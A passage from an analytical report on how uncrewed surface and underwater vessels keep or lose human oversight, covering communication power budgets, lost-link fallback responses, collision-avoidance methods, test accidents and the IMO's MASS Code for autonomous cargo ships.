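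The budget below uses the most favourable figure, 20 watts. The 2,700-watt-hour battery and the 12.5 watts for instruments come from UC San Diego's *Air Sea Interaction Waveglider Datasheet* (2020). A small broadband terminal draws 25 to 40 watts on average, according to Starlink's *Mini X Specifications*. The low-rate alternative is a 100-byte status report sent every minute over Iridium. Davis, Eriksen and Jones (2002), in *Autonomous Buoyancy-Driven Underwater Gliders*, predicted that Iridium would take 110 joules per kilobyte, so the reports would draw about 0.2 watts on average.

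| | Status report every minute | Continuous broadband |
|---|---|---|
| Power supplied | 20 W | 20 W |
| Instruments | 12.5 W | 12.5 W |
| Link | 0.2 W | 25–40 W |
| Balance | 7.3 W to spare | 17.5–32.5 W short |
| Time until a full battery is empty | No net drain | 3.5–6.4 days |

Turning off every instrument would not keep the broadband mission running, because the terminal alone needs more than 20 watts. In poor conditions, with only 5 watts coming in, even the vehicle that sends short reports would empty its battery in about two weeks unless its pilots turned some instruments off. Saildrone, a US company whose Explorer USVs run entirely on sun and wind, also has to plan around limited power. NASA reports that the company's engineers use solar records to choose the season and the instruments for each route.

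The spare 7.3 watts would, however, power the terminal for about ten minutes every hour. A supervisor could watch live during that time and get a status report every minute in between. A small vehicle built for long endurance at the surface therefore can't run broadband continuously, but it can stay in constant contact through short messages. The Wave Glider's standard link is an Iridium message modem, according to Marine Technology News' *Unmanned Surface Vessels*.

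Larger vehicles have more power to spare. *Increased Capacity for Payloads, Power*, an announcement from Liquid Robotics, describes a bigger model the company has developed for equipment that uses a lot of power and for places with little sun. On a vessel of more than 100 tons with engines and generators, 40 watts hardly matters.

### Why gliders work out of contact

Underwater gliders have far less power. Davis and colleagues list a 13-megajoule battery and an endurance of 330 days for the Spray glider, which means it uses less than half a watt on average. A 25-watt terminal would drain that battery in six days, even if it could work under water.

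Contact during a dive would require an acoustic relay, and using a ship as the relay would eliminate the savings from using a glider. In 2002 Davis and colleagues put the operating cost of a long glider mission at about $10,000, roughly the price of one day on a research ship. At that rate, a ship that followed a glider for 100 days would cost about $1 million. A Wave Glider would be a cheaper relay, and its typical speed of 1.3 knots is fast enough to follow a glider moving at 0.5 knots. However, the operators would need a second vehicle for every glider, and the glider would need power for a modem.

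Glider pilots usually work without a relay. *Spray Underwater Glider Operations* (Rudnick, Davis and Sherman, 2016) describes a web page where pilots queue commands for the glider to receive when it surfaces, typically every three to six hours. Between 2004 and the end of 2014, Spray gliders spent more than 28,000 days at sea this way. Nine of the 297 missions longer than five days ended with a lost glider, or one loss for every 8.6 years of operation.

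That is good evidence that a slow vehicle in deep water can manage with occasional contact. A glider covers only about 5 km in six hours. But Rudnick and colleagues also developed the glider and knew how to fix its faults. They cite a 2014 study by Brito and others in which European users' deep gliders had only an even chance of completing a 90-day mission.

*Improving Resource Management for Unattended Observation of the Marginal Ice Zone* proposes a glider for work under ice that would need only brief satellite updates about once a day. Longer gaps between updates save energy, but they give a fault more time to develop before anyone notices.

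### Radio silence

An enemy can locate a vessel by its transmissions. Two receivers in different places each measure the direction of the signal, and the vessel is where the two lines cross. An aircraft at 10,000 metres has a radio horizon of about 410 km. If its measurement is wrong by one degree, the line is off by about 1.7 km at a distance of 100 km, which is still close enough to know where to look.

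If a vessel sends video continuously, the enemy can take such measurements at any time of day. At the 40 bytes per second that Davis and colleagues predicted for Iridium, a 100-byte report takes 2.5 seconds, so hourly reports take one minute of transmission a day. A vessel travelling at 10 knots can also move 18.5 km between reports. Short reports reduce the risk, although even one can reveal that a vessel is in the area. A narrow beam aimed at a satellite also reduces the risk, because little of the signal reaches receivers at sea level.

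Complete secrecy requires the vessel to stop transmitting, but it can still receive signals. A GPS receiver, for example, finds its position without sending anything. A commander could broadcast a recall order at set times, and the vessel could obey without replying. People ashore could then intervene without being able to observe the vessel. A two-way broadband terminal would not work for this, because it has to transmit to keep its connection.

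A vessel that keeps radio silence could give up human oversight and gain very little secrecy if the enemy can see it anyway. Rear Admiral Doug Sasse, the US Navy's assessment chief, warned in April 2026 that a surface vessel crossing the Pacific has nothing to hide behind and may be under observation the whole way, according to Defense One's *Why the US can't copy Ukraine's robot navy* (2026).

Underwater vehicles gain more from operating without constant contact. The Orca can lay mines covertly from a 34-foot (10-metre) payload bay, according to ExecutiveGov's *Top 5 UUV and USV Use Cases at the Navy* (2026), but it could not stay covert if it surfaced every hour to report. Other missions require a vessel to attract attention. The Sea Archer USV can carry equipment for electromagnetic deception, according to AAP's *Leidos Australia launches into Australia-Pacific maritime autonomy domain*,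 and a decoy that is already transmitting loses little secrecy by communicating with its supervisor.

### Reach beyond a working link

A rule that requires constant contact keeps a vessel out of waters that are jammed or have no coverage. Suppose a jammer blocks every link within 100 km of a strait. A vessel at 20 knots would need about 5.4 hours to cross the affected area. If it has to turn back whenever contact fails, the enemy can keep it out of about 31,000 square kilometres of sea by jamming alone.

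Navies often value uncrewed vessels in dangerous waters for a different reason, which is that they put no crew at risk. The Maritime Executive reports that Hung Cao, the acting US Navy secretary, said underwater vehicles cleared mines from the Strait of Hormuz in 2026 and that the job would have been impossible in contested waters without them. The crews were safer because they were elsewhere, whether or not they could communicate with the vehicles.

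The six advantages therefore leave room for different amounts of human oversight:

| Advantage | What it requires | Oversight that can remain |
|---|---|---|
| More vessels per operator | Less human attention | Constant status reports, help when needed |
| Faster reactions | No waiting for approval | Live observation, correction afterwards |
| Lower cost | Nobody on board, few operators | Constant status reports, help when needed |
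| Endurance at the surface | No continuous broadband on small vehicles | Frequent short messages, live pictures at intervals |
| Endurance under water | Being out of contact between windows | New orders at each surfacing |
| Secrecy | No transmissions from the vessel | One-way orders, if they reach it |
| Reach into jammed or uncovered waters | Working without a link | Limits set before departure |

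Oversight conflicts sharply only with secrecy, reach and endurance under water. In the other cases, people may have to give up steering the vessel or approving every action, but they can stay in contact with it.

### An uncrewed vessel in a carrier group

On 14 October 2026 Cao announced that an uncrewed vessel had deployed with the aircraft carrier USS Theodore Roosevelt and its escorts. No US carrier group had previously deployed with an uncrewed vessel too large to stow on a ship. The carrier left San Diego on 8 October according to The Maritime Executive, but in late September according to *Carrier strike group deploys with uncrewed ship in US Navy first* (2026), a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times. The Navy did not name the vessel, but a person familiar with it told Bloomberg it was the 145-ton Seahawk. Leidos (2026), which built Seahawk, had said in September that the vessel was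 operating with the group.

Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute told Breaking Defense that Seahawk's deployment showed medium uncrewed surface vessels had gone from "science project" to part of the operational fleet. The deployment is much weaker evidence that they can operate alone, because Leidos describes Seahawk as working within the group's command and communications network, with escorts nearby to refuel it or send help. The company also says Seahawk can switch to other communication links and follow waypoints without GPS. A more relevant case is its sister vessel Sea Hunter, which sailed autonomously for more than 2,000 nautical miles (3,700 km) from Hawaii to San Diego in 2026, although "autonomously" doesn't rule out a person watching over a satellite link.

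The Navy's requirement for new medium USVs shows why Admiral Caudle contrasted Ukraine's success with crossing 5,000 nautical miles of Pacific. The vessels must have a range of 2,500 nautical miles at 25 knots with up to 25 tons of payload, according to The Maritime Executive's *Prototype Warfare* (2026). A vessel that just met this requirement would take 200 hours to cover Caudle's distance and would have to refuel halfway. Sasse adds that a vessel that can keep up with a carrier and has 30 days' endurance starts to resemble a frigate or destroyer, which makes it hard to keep cheap.

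### Losing the controlling ship

Operators on a nearby warship can control an uncrewed vessel without a satellite. With antennas 30 and 10 metres above the water, the two can communicate directly when they are up to about 35 km apart. But if a missile or a fire disables the warship, every uncrewed vessel controlled from it loses its supervisors at once.

Controlling many uncrewed vessels from one ship works against one of the main reasons for buying them. The Navy wants to spread its capability over more hulls, so that it has less to lose in any one ship, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Navy Large Unmanned Surface and Undersea Vehicles*. If one ship controlled twelve vessels, sinking it would leave all twelve unsupervised, compared with only four if the vessels were divided equally among three ships. The two surviving ships could then take on two more vessels each, but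 their operators' workload would rise by half during an attack.

A second ship can take over an uncrewed vessel only if it has a spare radio, is within range, holds the codes the vessel accepts and knows the vessel's orders. Sharing the codes and orders regularly keeps the second ship ready, but it also gives an enemy more transmissions to locate.

When signals stop, the vessel also has no sure way to determine why. Its controlling ship may have sunk, a jammer may be blocking the link, or the ship may be keeping radio silence. If the vessel accepts a new controller too easily, an enemy could impersonate one or two friendly ships could send conflicting orders, but if its rules are too strict, it may refuse a legitimate replacement. Commanders can reduce these risks by deciding before departure which ships may take control and in what order.

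They also have to decide who becomes responsible. Defense One reports that Rear Admiral Derek Trinque, who directs the Navy's surface warfare division, expects commanding officers to remain accountable for uncrewed systems. If one of those officers is killed, someone else has to take over both the controls and that responsibility. Handing control to a centre on land means the vessel doesn't have to rely on another warship, but it does have to rely on a satellite network.

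### Ukraine's remotely steered boats

Ukraine's sea drones are strong evidence that uncrewed vessels can be effective in war without much autonomy. Ukraine sank at least eight Russian warships with a small fleet of them in 2023 and 2024, according to Defense One. People steered most of the drones. The boats also changed quickly. The Sea Baby started as an explosive boat for one-way attacks and later became a reusable one that could carry several rocket launchers, the Miami Herald reports.

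In *Mass Drones to Save Missiles*, Keating credits the combination of uncrewed boats and missiles for much of the damage to Russia's position in the Black Sea. Even so, constant human steering clearly did not make the boats useless or too expensive.

Geography helped a great deal. Sasse points to the small sea, the wooded shores where crews could hide the boats, and the short distance to the target. The table compares a straight run from Odesa to Sevastopol with Caudle's Pacific crossing, both at 25 knots. The last row assumes that long network outages occur at random, on average once every 1,000 hours.

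| | Odesa to Sevastopol | 5,000 nautical miles of Pacific |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | About 300 km | 9,260 km |
| Duration | 6.5 hours | 200 hours |
| Eight-hour operator shifts | 1 | 25 |
| Video sent at 4 megabits per second | 12 gigabytes | 360 gigabytes |
| Chance of at least one long outage | 0.6% | 18% |

When Ukraine used the boats as weapons, it also needed the link only for the trip out. Losing a $250,000 boat to a failed connection was painful but affordable, and Ukraine could send several at once. A medium vessel has to come back, and it carries far more valuable equipment. Satellite coverage was good enough for most Black Sea missions, although the 2022 attack failed where coverage ended.

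The Pacific figures are a good reason not to steer a vessel by hand for 200 hours, but a weaker reason not to supervise it, because a medium USV has enough power for a satellite terminal and may need little attention in open water.

Parts of the Pacific are also more like the Black Sea. US commanders want sea drones to help stop a Chinese advance across the Taiwan Strait, which is only about 130 km wide at its narrowest. Boats launched from Taiwan's coast would travel a shorter distance than Ukraine's, so people might be able to steer them if the control links survived Chinese jamming. The US could also carry small boats across the ocean on a ship and launch them a few hours from their target. Operators could then steer them much as Ukraine's do, but the mission would depend on the ship surviving the journey.

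## What the vessel does when nobody can reach it

A vessel out of contact still follows the instructions people gave it before departure. Those instructions have to cover the planned work and what to do if contact fails unexpectedly.

### Setting limits before departure

Suppose a company sends a USV to map a square of seabed 20 km on each side for ten days, with a contact window every six hours. The planners first draw a boundary on the chart and mark places inside it that the vessel must avoid, such as a wind farm. At 10 knots the vessel travels about 310 metres in a minute, so if it needs a minute to detect the boundary and turn, the planners have to draw the boundary at least that far from the danger.

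Operators also have to tell other people where the vessel will be, because a boundary on its chart doesn't keep a ferry out. MarineLink's *Coast Guard Issues Notice on Unmanned Vessels* reports that the US Coast Guard found several uncrewed operations in and near major West Coast port approaches that nobody had coordinated with local port officials.

Contact windows also let supervisors judge when silence should cause alarm. If the vessel misses a window, they learn within six hours that something may be wrong. By then, a vessel travelling at 10 knots could be 111 km from its last reported position, but the area limit reduces the search to the 20 km square unless the vessel has lost power and drifted out.

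The planners then decide which actions the software may take. The survey vessel may turn aside for another ship and then return to its line, but it may not choose a new area to survey. The International Maritime Organization (IMO) recommends a similar restriction for cargo ships in its *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* (2026), under which the navigation system should not be able to use or change a voyage plan until the ship's master has approved it.

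The vessel should end its mission without waiting for permission in some conditions, such as water in the hull, a failed radar or low fuel. For example, if it burns 2 litres per kilometre and is 150 km from port, it needs 300 litres to get home. With a 30% reserve, it should turn back when 390 litres remain.

After the voyage, people study the logs and adjust the limits for the next one. IMO recommends keeping logs for at least 30 days, with enough detail to reconstruct automated decisions. That minimum is short for a vessel that stays out for months, because the record of a near miss in the first week could be gone before anyone reads it. While countries were still negotiating the MASS Code, Spain and the United Arab Emirates' *Comments for consideration in the finalization of the MASS Code* (2026) proposed that ships also automatically store the time of every fallback response, on board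 and ashore.

### Noticing that the link is gone

A vessel detects a lost link when expected messages stop arriving. For example, the control centre can send a short "heartbeat" message every second, and the vessel restarts a timer each time one arrives. If the timer passes a set limit, the vessel treats the link as lost. A heartbeat shows that the computers are connected, but not that an operator is awake and at the screens. Checking that would require the operator to press a button at intervals.

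If the time limit is too short, the vessel reacts to harmless interruptions. With a link like the one on the cruise ship Silver Muse, a vessel that stopped at every interruption would stop 66 times a day. If the limit is too long, the vessel may wait for help until it can no longer avoid an accident. The longest safe wait is

longest wait = time until danger − time the vessel needs to avoid it

In the head-on meeting described earlier, detecting the other ship and turning clear took 120 of the 270 seconds, so the uncrewed ship could wait 150 seconds for a person before turning by itself. In open ocean with nothing on the radar, it could wait for hours.

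Because no single time limit suits both cases, it makes sense for the vessel to respond in stages. An autopilot can take over the steering within a second or two, the vessel can slow down after a minute, and it can head for a meeting point after several hours. *Comments on document MSC 109/5* (2024), a proposal by the Republic of Korea and the International Chamber of Shipping (ICS), also recommended an escalating response, in which the ship would first try to restore normal operation, then take recovery actions, and turn to an emergency plan if those failed.

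Planners also need a rule for returning control to the operator when the link comes back. If the vessel hands back control as soon as one message arrives, the operator may still have outdated information and the link may fail again. It is safer for the vessel to wait until the link has been stable for a while and the operator has accepted control.

### When each response is wrong

A USV that is holding position can still be hit by another vessel. On 10 August 2024, a 45-foot (14-metre) motorboat travelling at about 20 knots hit a 4.8-metre NOAA research USV that was holding position on Lake Erie. The impact threw the motorboat's operator to the deck and destroyed the USV, according to The Maritime Executive's *NTSB Calls for Better Regulation of USV Navigational Safety*. Boating Industry's *NTSB Calls for Stronger Safety Standards for Uncrewed Surface Vessels* (2026) reports that the USV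 was in a mode that brought it back whenever it drifted out of a 150-foot-radius (46-metre) circle. Its pilot was monitoring it from home with its cameras turned off. The waves were three feet high, and only about a foot of the USV's hull showed above the water.

The pilot was still in contact with the vessel, but a vessel that holds position after losing contact faces the same danger, and nobody can move it. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigated the collision, recommended that NOAA match its monitoring to what each vessel can actually do by itself and to where and how it is operating.

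Slowing down gives the vessel more time to react, but it can create new encounters in a shipping lane. If the vessel slows to 5 knots while the other ships travel at 15, every ship up to 10 nautical miles behind it will catch up within an hour, which wouldn't happen if it kept pace with them.

Continuing on the planned route after losing contact usually works in open ocean. It is the wrong choice if the route leads into a harbour entrance, or if contact failed because a wave broke the mast that carried both the antenna and the radar, leaving the vessel unable to detect obstacles.

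Returning home may take the vessel back through a storm or a jammed area. It can also take longer than continuing. A vessel 1,500 nautical miles into a 2,500-mile crossing is 500 miles closer to its destination than to its starting point. If a network failure cuts off a whole fleet and every boat heads for the same point, boats that were kilometres apart converge with nobody supervising them.

Anchoring holds a vessel in place without using its engines, but an ordinary anchor can't reach the bottom in 4,000 metres of water. In shallower water it may catch a power cable or a pipeline, so planners have to mark suitable places beforehand.

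An underwater vehicle can surface to restore contact, but not beneath an ice shelf, and in a shipping lane it may come up in front of a ship. A military vehicle also gives up its secrecy by surfacing. The Maritime Executive's *UK Tests Out Drone Boats for Maintaining Comms with Submersibles* describes a British project that avoids the need to surface. Four-foot (1.2-metre) sailing drones listen for a submersible's acoustic signals, so people can check that it is working while it stays submerged. But if the drones only listen, nobody can use them to send it new orders.

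### One vessel in three places

The table applies these responses to a 50-metre USV that loses all its links while travelling at 12 knots. Its radar and collision avoidance still work. The times are illustrative, and avoiding a collision takes priority over every entry.

| | Open ocean | Traffic lane | Near ice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait before changing the plan | 10 minutes (3.7 km) | 30 seconds (185 m) | 1 minute (370 m) |
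| First response | Stay on the route and try every link | Stay in the lane at the speed of nearby ships | Slow to 5 knots and turn away from the ice |
| If contact stays lost | After 6 hours, go to an agreed meeting point | Leave at the next planned exit and hold position outside the lane | Follow its own track back to open water and keep clear of drifting ice |
| Response to avoid | Returning home at once | Stopping | Holding position beside the ice |
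| Reason | Most outages end soon, and the detour wastes fuel | Ships behind have to avoid it | The ice can drift onto it |

Ice 3 nautical miles away and drifting towards the vessel at 1 knot will arrive in three hours. The vessel also has to determine which column applies. A chart shows the traffic lanes, but ice moves, so the vessel needs a recent ice report or sensors that can detect ice.

### How a vessel avoids collisions by itself

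Collision-avoidance software combines radar with the positions that other ships broadcast by radio through the automatic identification system (AIS) to estimate each ship's course and speed. In one common method, which Christensen and colleagues describe, the software then simulates a set of possible courses and speeds for its own vessel. It gives each a score that combines the risk of collision, any breach of the collision regulations and the effort of the manoeuvre. The vessel follows the best option, and the software repeats the calculation as the situation changes.

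The basic calculation is how close two ships will come if neither changes course or speed. If r is the other ship's position relative to the vessel and v is its relative velocity, then

time to closest approach = −(r · v) / |v|²

closest distance = |r + v × time to closest approach|

For example, a USV is heading north at 10 knots. Another ship is 4 nautical miles north and 3 nautical miles east of it, heading west at 8 knots. They will be closest in 23 minutes, about 290 metres apart. The USV has to give way because the other ship is crossing from its starboard side.

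| USV's option | Closest distance | Where it crosses the other ship's path |
|---|---|---|
| Keep course and speed | 0.3 km | Just behind |
| Turn 30° to starboard | 3.1 km | Behind |
| Turn 30° to port | 2.8 km | In front |
| Slow to 5 knots | 3.3 km | Behind |

Both turns keep the ships a good distance apart, but the software should give the turn to port a worse score because, under the rules, the vessel giving way should avoid crossing in front of the other ship. Slowing down leaves the most room, but the other crew may not notice it as easily as a turn.

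The collision rules leave much to judgement. They call for action "in ample time", a "safe speed" and "good seamanship", and a programmer has to turn each phrase into numbers. The ship with right of way must hold its course at first, but must act if the other ship's manoeuvre alone can't prevent a collision. With several ships nearby, a turn that avoids one may create a risk of collision with another.

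The calculation also works only for vessels the sensors have detected. The NTSB concluded that the fibreglass USV on Lake Erie would probably have given only a weak radar return. Many small boats are hard for an uncrewed ship to detect for the same reason.

### Recognising what a danger means

A blue-and-white flag on a buoy means there may be divers below, but a vessel can't tell that from geometry. In December 2025 Christensen and colleagues tested whether vision-language models, AI models that interpret both images and text, could recognise such dangers and choose a safe manoeuvre to follow until an operator took over. They used 40 harbour scenes from a research boat's camera, ten each with a diver's flag, a person in the water, a fire and a warning sign. They added the fires and signs with an image generator.

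Separate software found the water in each picture and drew up to 15 short, straight, numbered paths across it. Each model tested described the danger and picked a path, or chose 0 to hold position. Another AI model scored the descriptions from 0 to 1. The best average score was 0.87, from a model that took 30 seconds to answer. A faster one scored 0.83 and answered in less than 6 seconds.

Choosing a path was harder. At least 11 people judged which paths were acceptable in each scene. The best model, using the majority choice from three attempts, picked an acceptable path in 68% of scenes and took about 16 seconds per attempt. The path farthest to starboard was acceptable in 50% of scenes, and holding position was acceptable in 45%. The model's advantage over always choosing the path farthest to starboard is uncertain because there were only 40 scenes and the 95% confidence intervals overlap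 (52 to 80% for the model, 35 to 65% for the starboard path).

For the fire scenes, the researchers simulated the boat following its chosen path at 1 knot. After a minute, it was on average 3.5 metres farther from the fire than at the start, while a boat that kept its course was 4.3 metres closer. The models did much worse on small details. About 64% of their descriptions of scenes with a diver's flag scored in the bottom quarter of all descriptions, compared with 1% for fires.

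The researchers also made five runs on the water. A person triggered each alert by hand, the model took about 30 seconds to choose a path, and an operator later took over with a joystick. The runs show that the handover works, but they did not test whether the boat could notice danger by itself.

The researchers reached the models over the internet, which is the bigger limitation for a vessel out of contact. If a request fails, the boat holds position, which may be the wrong response. The researchers suggest running smaller models on board. The models they tested, including OpenAI's GPT-5, are now more than a year old. Newer ones may choose better paths, but a boat would still need a connection to use a model ashore.

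### Remote steering only where the vessel can save itself

In May 2026, Brettin and colleagues made a proposal for road vehicles that starts from a similar weakness. They describe an automated car that reaches a construction site its software can't handle, so a remote driver steers it through. If the connection fails halfway, the only backup is the same software that couldn't handle the site.

The researchers would therefore give the car a separate system built only to reach a low-risk state, and permit remote driving only where that system works. This system has an easier task than the main software because it doesn't have to finish the trip. The car's safety would no longer depend on a reliable connection, but a remote driver could not drive it everywhere its main software fails. They would allow exceptions, such as rescuing people in a disaster.

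At sea, the rule would let an operator steer a vessel through a crowded anchorage only if the vessel could get out again on its own. This would be harder to apply than on a road, because the standard definition of a low-risk state for a car is a stable stop, and a ship that stops its engines drifts. Brettin and colleagues support the proposal with an argument and an example rather than a test, so nobody yet knows how much it would restrict remote operation in practice.

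### The Navy test accidents of 2025

The two US Navy accidents mentioned earlier happened with people nearby. On 23 June 2025, support boats in California were towing uncrewed boats out to sea for a test. The uncrewed boats' engines were in neutral and their autonomy mode was off, according to Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, quoted in Isegoria's *The autonomy software wasn't supposed to be enabled* (2026). One uncrewed boat capsized the support boat towing it. A Navy spokesperson told DefenseScoop that, according to a preliminary investigation, an "inadvertent command" had turned on the uncrewed boat's engine.

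The link was therefore working, and the boat executed a command that nobody had meant to send. Locking the engine off during towing could have prevented the accident, whatever command arrived.

The boat that stalled in July appears to have been a Saronic Corsair. Operators were trying to diagnose a software problem when a BlackSea Technologies boat approached at high speed, hit a wave, rode over the Corsair's foredeck and seemed to keep going, according to The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025).

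The causes are only partly known. TRT World reports that Reuters' source for both accidents said the failures included communication breakdowns between the boats' onboard systems and separate autonomy software. The Pentagon then paused a contract worth almost $20 million with L3Harris, one of the companies supplying that software, without explaining why, so the pause doesn't show that L3Harris was at fault. Neither account reports whether the moving boat detected the stalled one or had its collision avoidance switched on.

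That second possibility is realistic because testers sometimes turn off safety functions. After an autonomous vessel in test mode struck a rowing boat, Professional Mariner's *Autonomous vessel was in test mode when it struck rowing scull* advised companies to tell port officials how they will manage the risk when they turn off collision avoidance.

### Evidence from long voyages

Uncrewed surface vessels have made successful voyages of several days, but these are still short compared with what designers promise. The US defence research agency DARPA developed the 180-foot (55-metre) Defiant to operate for up to a year without human intervention. Its first ocean passage, in September 2025, covered more than 1,100 nautical miles (2,000 km) in five days, according to DARPA's *NOMARS At-Sea Demo*. The ship then sailed another 1,000 nautical miles. Engineers modified it over the winter to improve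 reliability, and in March 2026 they were still running acceptance trials of its improved navigation and machinery software.

Shephard Media's *SOF Week 2026* (2026) reports that a smaller US Navy boat, the T38, spent eight days at sea without an escort. It travelled about 400 nautical miles into the Pacific, held position for an extended period and returned by itself. As the testers had planned, it ran on one engine for two of those days.

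People often monitor longer missions throughout. From April to November 2026, six 33-foot (10-metre) Saildrone Voyagers worked on the Great Lakes for the US Coast Guard. Pilots in three time zones controlled them around the clock, according to MarineLink's *Coast Guard Wraps Up Seasonal Great Lakes USV Evaluation* (2026). Engineers at NIWC Atlantic, a US Navy technology centre, tracked a small uncrewed vessel called Lightfish after it set out across the Atlantic from South Carolina in June 2025.

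A few days without a failure are weak evidence of how a vessel will perform over a year. If failures occur at random, a vessel that fails once every 2.7 days on average still has a 5% chance of going eight days without one. To be 95% confident that a type of vessel fails less than once a year on average, its operators would need about three years of sailing without a failure.

A fleet can build that record quickly, since six vessels working from April to November accumulate about 3.5 years of operation. But the operators would also have to publish how often something failed and how often a person stepped in. DARPA's log and MarineLink's report give neither figure. The Spray gliders described earlier have a much more informative record, but they are far slower than these vessels.

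### What planners can't foresee

No set of limits can cover everything that might happen at sea. Brettin and colleagues likewise point out that a car designed for all conditions would have to cope with floods and forest fires, which human drivers often can't handle either.

Planners can reply that a narrower mission leaves less to foresee. A vessel that stays 200 nautical miles offshore, for example, will rarely need to recognise a diver's flag. Ten conditions that can each be present or absent, such as darkness, fog, ice and fishing boats, make 1,024 combinations. Ruling out six of them leaves 16 combinations, few enough to simulate each one.

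The reply is good as long as the limits hold, but planners control only where the vessel goes, not what comes towards it. The USV on Lake Erie only had to stay within 46 metres of a point, and the danger came from outside that circle. Fog can arrive on a mission planned for clear weather. Planners still have to prepare the vessel for fog, because it must then notice that conditions have changed and get to safety.

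Narrow limits also reduce how much the vessel can work. If it may work only in daylight and the sea is calm enough on 60% of days, it can work about 30% of the time.

Planners can also choose vessels and waters where an unexpected failure would do little harm. The small glider Redwing posed little danger to others during its four-month drift, but a 50-metre ship adrift for that long would be a serious hazard.

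## International rules for cargo ships without crew

For merchant ships, the flag state (the country that registers the ship) is mainly responsible for judging whether an uncrewed ship's limits and its plan for lost contact are good enough. Since 1 July 2026, flag states have had a common text to work from, the voluntary MASS Code. It requires that people can always take over, but also includes instructions for what the ship does when they can't.

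### Which ships the Code covers

The Code covers cargo ships under the general chapter of SOLAS, the main treaty on safety at sea. In practice these are ships of at least 500 gross tonnage on international voyages. Genbu and Yara Birkeland sail between ports in their own countries, so the Code applies to them only if Japan and Norway choose to use it. IMO also excludes high-speed cargo craft, warships, naval auxiliaries and other government ships on non-commercial service, so the Code does not cover Seahawk or NOAA's survey boats.

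The Code applies to each autonomous or remotely operated function separately, so a ship with a full crew on board can come under it. This happens only if the technology adds to or replaces work that the crew would otherwise do, and the flag state concludes that existing rules are impracticable or insufficient for it. In *What IMO's MASS Code means for remote control and autonomy at sea*, Kasimatis expects flag states and classification societies, the companies that check and certify ships, to keep assessing projects case by case. Kasimatis writes for one of those companies, DNV, but the Code's approval process is consistent with this expectation.

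The Code is voluntary, so its clauses use "should" where a binding text would use "shall". Germany's *Proposed Amendments to chapter 15 (Human Element) of the MASS Code* (2025), a draft with visible edits, replaces one word with the other in several places.

### Two sets of clauses

The clauses on human control and the clauses on working without it cover much the same subjects:

| Subject | Human control | Working without it |
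|---|---|---|
| Who acts | Operators should "always be able and prepared to take over" autonomous functions (8.7.2) | Autonomous equipment determines its own actions under specified conditions (4.2) |
| Who is in charge | A human master is responsible in every mode and has the means to intervene when necessary (8.7.3) | The ship enters a predefined fallback state if it leaves its operational envelope (8.4.1) |
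| Stepping in | Operators get ample time and enough information (8.7.4), and an override works immediately (16.5) | The ship avoids harming people, other ships and the environment until it is back within its envelope (8.4.3) |
| The link | Ship and remote operations centre maintain connectivity (17.1) | The ship has measures for disconnection, including a fallback state when necessary (17.2.9) |

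The Code sets no maximum delay or minimum availability and does not define "ample time". A flag state that accepted 2.9 minutes, the captains' average in the survey described earlier, would approve ships that a stricter state would reject.

### An hour without contact in mid-ocean

Suppose a container ship with nobody on board is crossing an ocean at 15 knots, 800 nautical miles from land. Its software steers while its master supervises from a remote operations centre. The satellite network then fails for an hour, long enough for the ship to travel 28 km at that speed. The ship's radar and collision avoidance keep working.

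What the ship should do depends on its operational envelope, which the applicant describes and the flag state reviews before approving the ship. The envelope has to cover the area of operation, including coverage and connectivity. Two ships with identical equipment could therefore respond to the same outage in different ways:

| | Envelope requires a link everywhere | Envelope allows gaps in open ocean |
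|---|---|---|
| Status during the outage | Outside the envelope | Degraded, but inside the envelope |
| What the ship does | Enters its fallback state, for example by slowing down | Continues on its approved route |
| When contact returns | Follows a set procedure to resume normal operation | Carries on, and the master reviews the record |
| Can anyone ashore override it? | No | No |

A ship is in a degraded state when it has a fault that it can tolerate as a whole. If the radar also failed and the fallback state could no longer keep the ship safe, the ship would move to a contingency plan.

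What a ship should do when it loses communication can also depend on the cause. After a security incident, such as a cyberattack, IMO recommends that the ship enter a fallback state and stay there until secure contact returns. That would apply even to the ship with the more permissive envelope, if it could tell an attack from an ordinary failure.

Under another clause, the ship should be able to notify its remote operators when it enters a fallback state, but it cannot do so during the outage, when every link is down. The centre would have to infer what the ship is doing from the approved plan and the time of the last message.

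Under the Code, connectivity should stay "at capacity" when one part of the system fails. If the system includes the satellite network, the ship needs a second network that can carry the same load, which a low-rate messaging link could not do. If it includes only the equipment on the ship and in the centre, a spare terminal on the same network might be enough. The Code defines a system broadly, as interacting elements with a common purpose, which favours including the satellite network but does not settle the matter. A second broadband network would add considerably to the ship's costs.

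The text requires the ship to have a planned response that its owners can test and that does not create an intolerable risk. It also keeps the master responsible throughout. The flag state must decide how long a gap in communication is acceptable, whether the ship may keep sailing during it, and how independent the communication links must be.

### Whether the Code requires unbroken contact

Nobody can take over during that hour, so on a literal reading the ship does not meet the requirement that operators "always" be able to do so. The master should also receive alerts at all times, but receives none during that hour.

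There are good reasons not to read the Code so literally. Besides the clauses in the table, it calls for machinery that tolerates a lost connection. Its guidance on describing the operational envelope mentions "areas requiring connectivity", which would be an odd phrase if every area required it. It also allows connectivity requirements to vary between phases of a voyage. If every loss of contact broke the Code, there would be little reason to specify how a ship should behave during one.

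Under another clause, the master should be on board if there are "crew or persons on board". Read literally and on its own, this means a crewless ship that picks up a shipwrecked sailor in mid-ocean immediately needs a master on board. But the chapter on rescue calls for a way for rescued people to talk to the remote operations centre, which makes most sense if nobody else is on board to help them.

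A defender of the literal reading could answer that a ship could still follow the Code by keeping a few people on board for ocean crossings, as Genbu does on its coastal route, to take over whenever the link failed. The Code's structure gives this answer some support. The clause on taking over is in a part that always applies, while the connectivity chapter is in a part whose chapters a flag state may agree to waive. But that waiver would hardly help a crewless ship, because the certificate for its remote operations centre must confirm that the centre meets the connectivity chapter.

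On balance, the Code is best read as requiring a controlled response to lost contact rather than continuous contact. The case for this reading is much stronger for accidental gaps than for planned ones. An owner who wanted a ship to sail for a week without contact to save on satellite fees could cite the phrase about areas requiring connectivity, but would struggle to explain how the master had the means to intervene when necessary.

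### A contradiction or a capability gap

Shani Friedman, a specialist in the law of the sea, argues in *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships* (2026) that requiring human oversight seems to contradict the definition of an autonomous ship as one that works without human intervention. Friedman considers this a more basic problem than lost links. The analysis rests on an advanced draft of the Code, as the final text was not yet public. That draft acknowledged the apparent contradiction but did not resolve it, so Friedman doubts that a completely autonomous function can exist under the Code.

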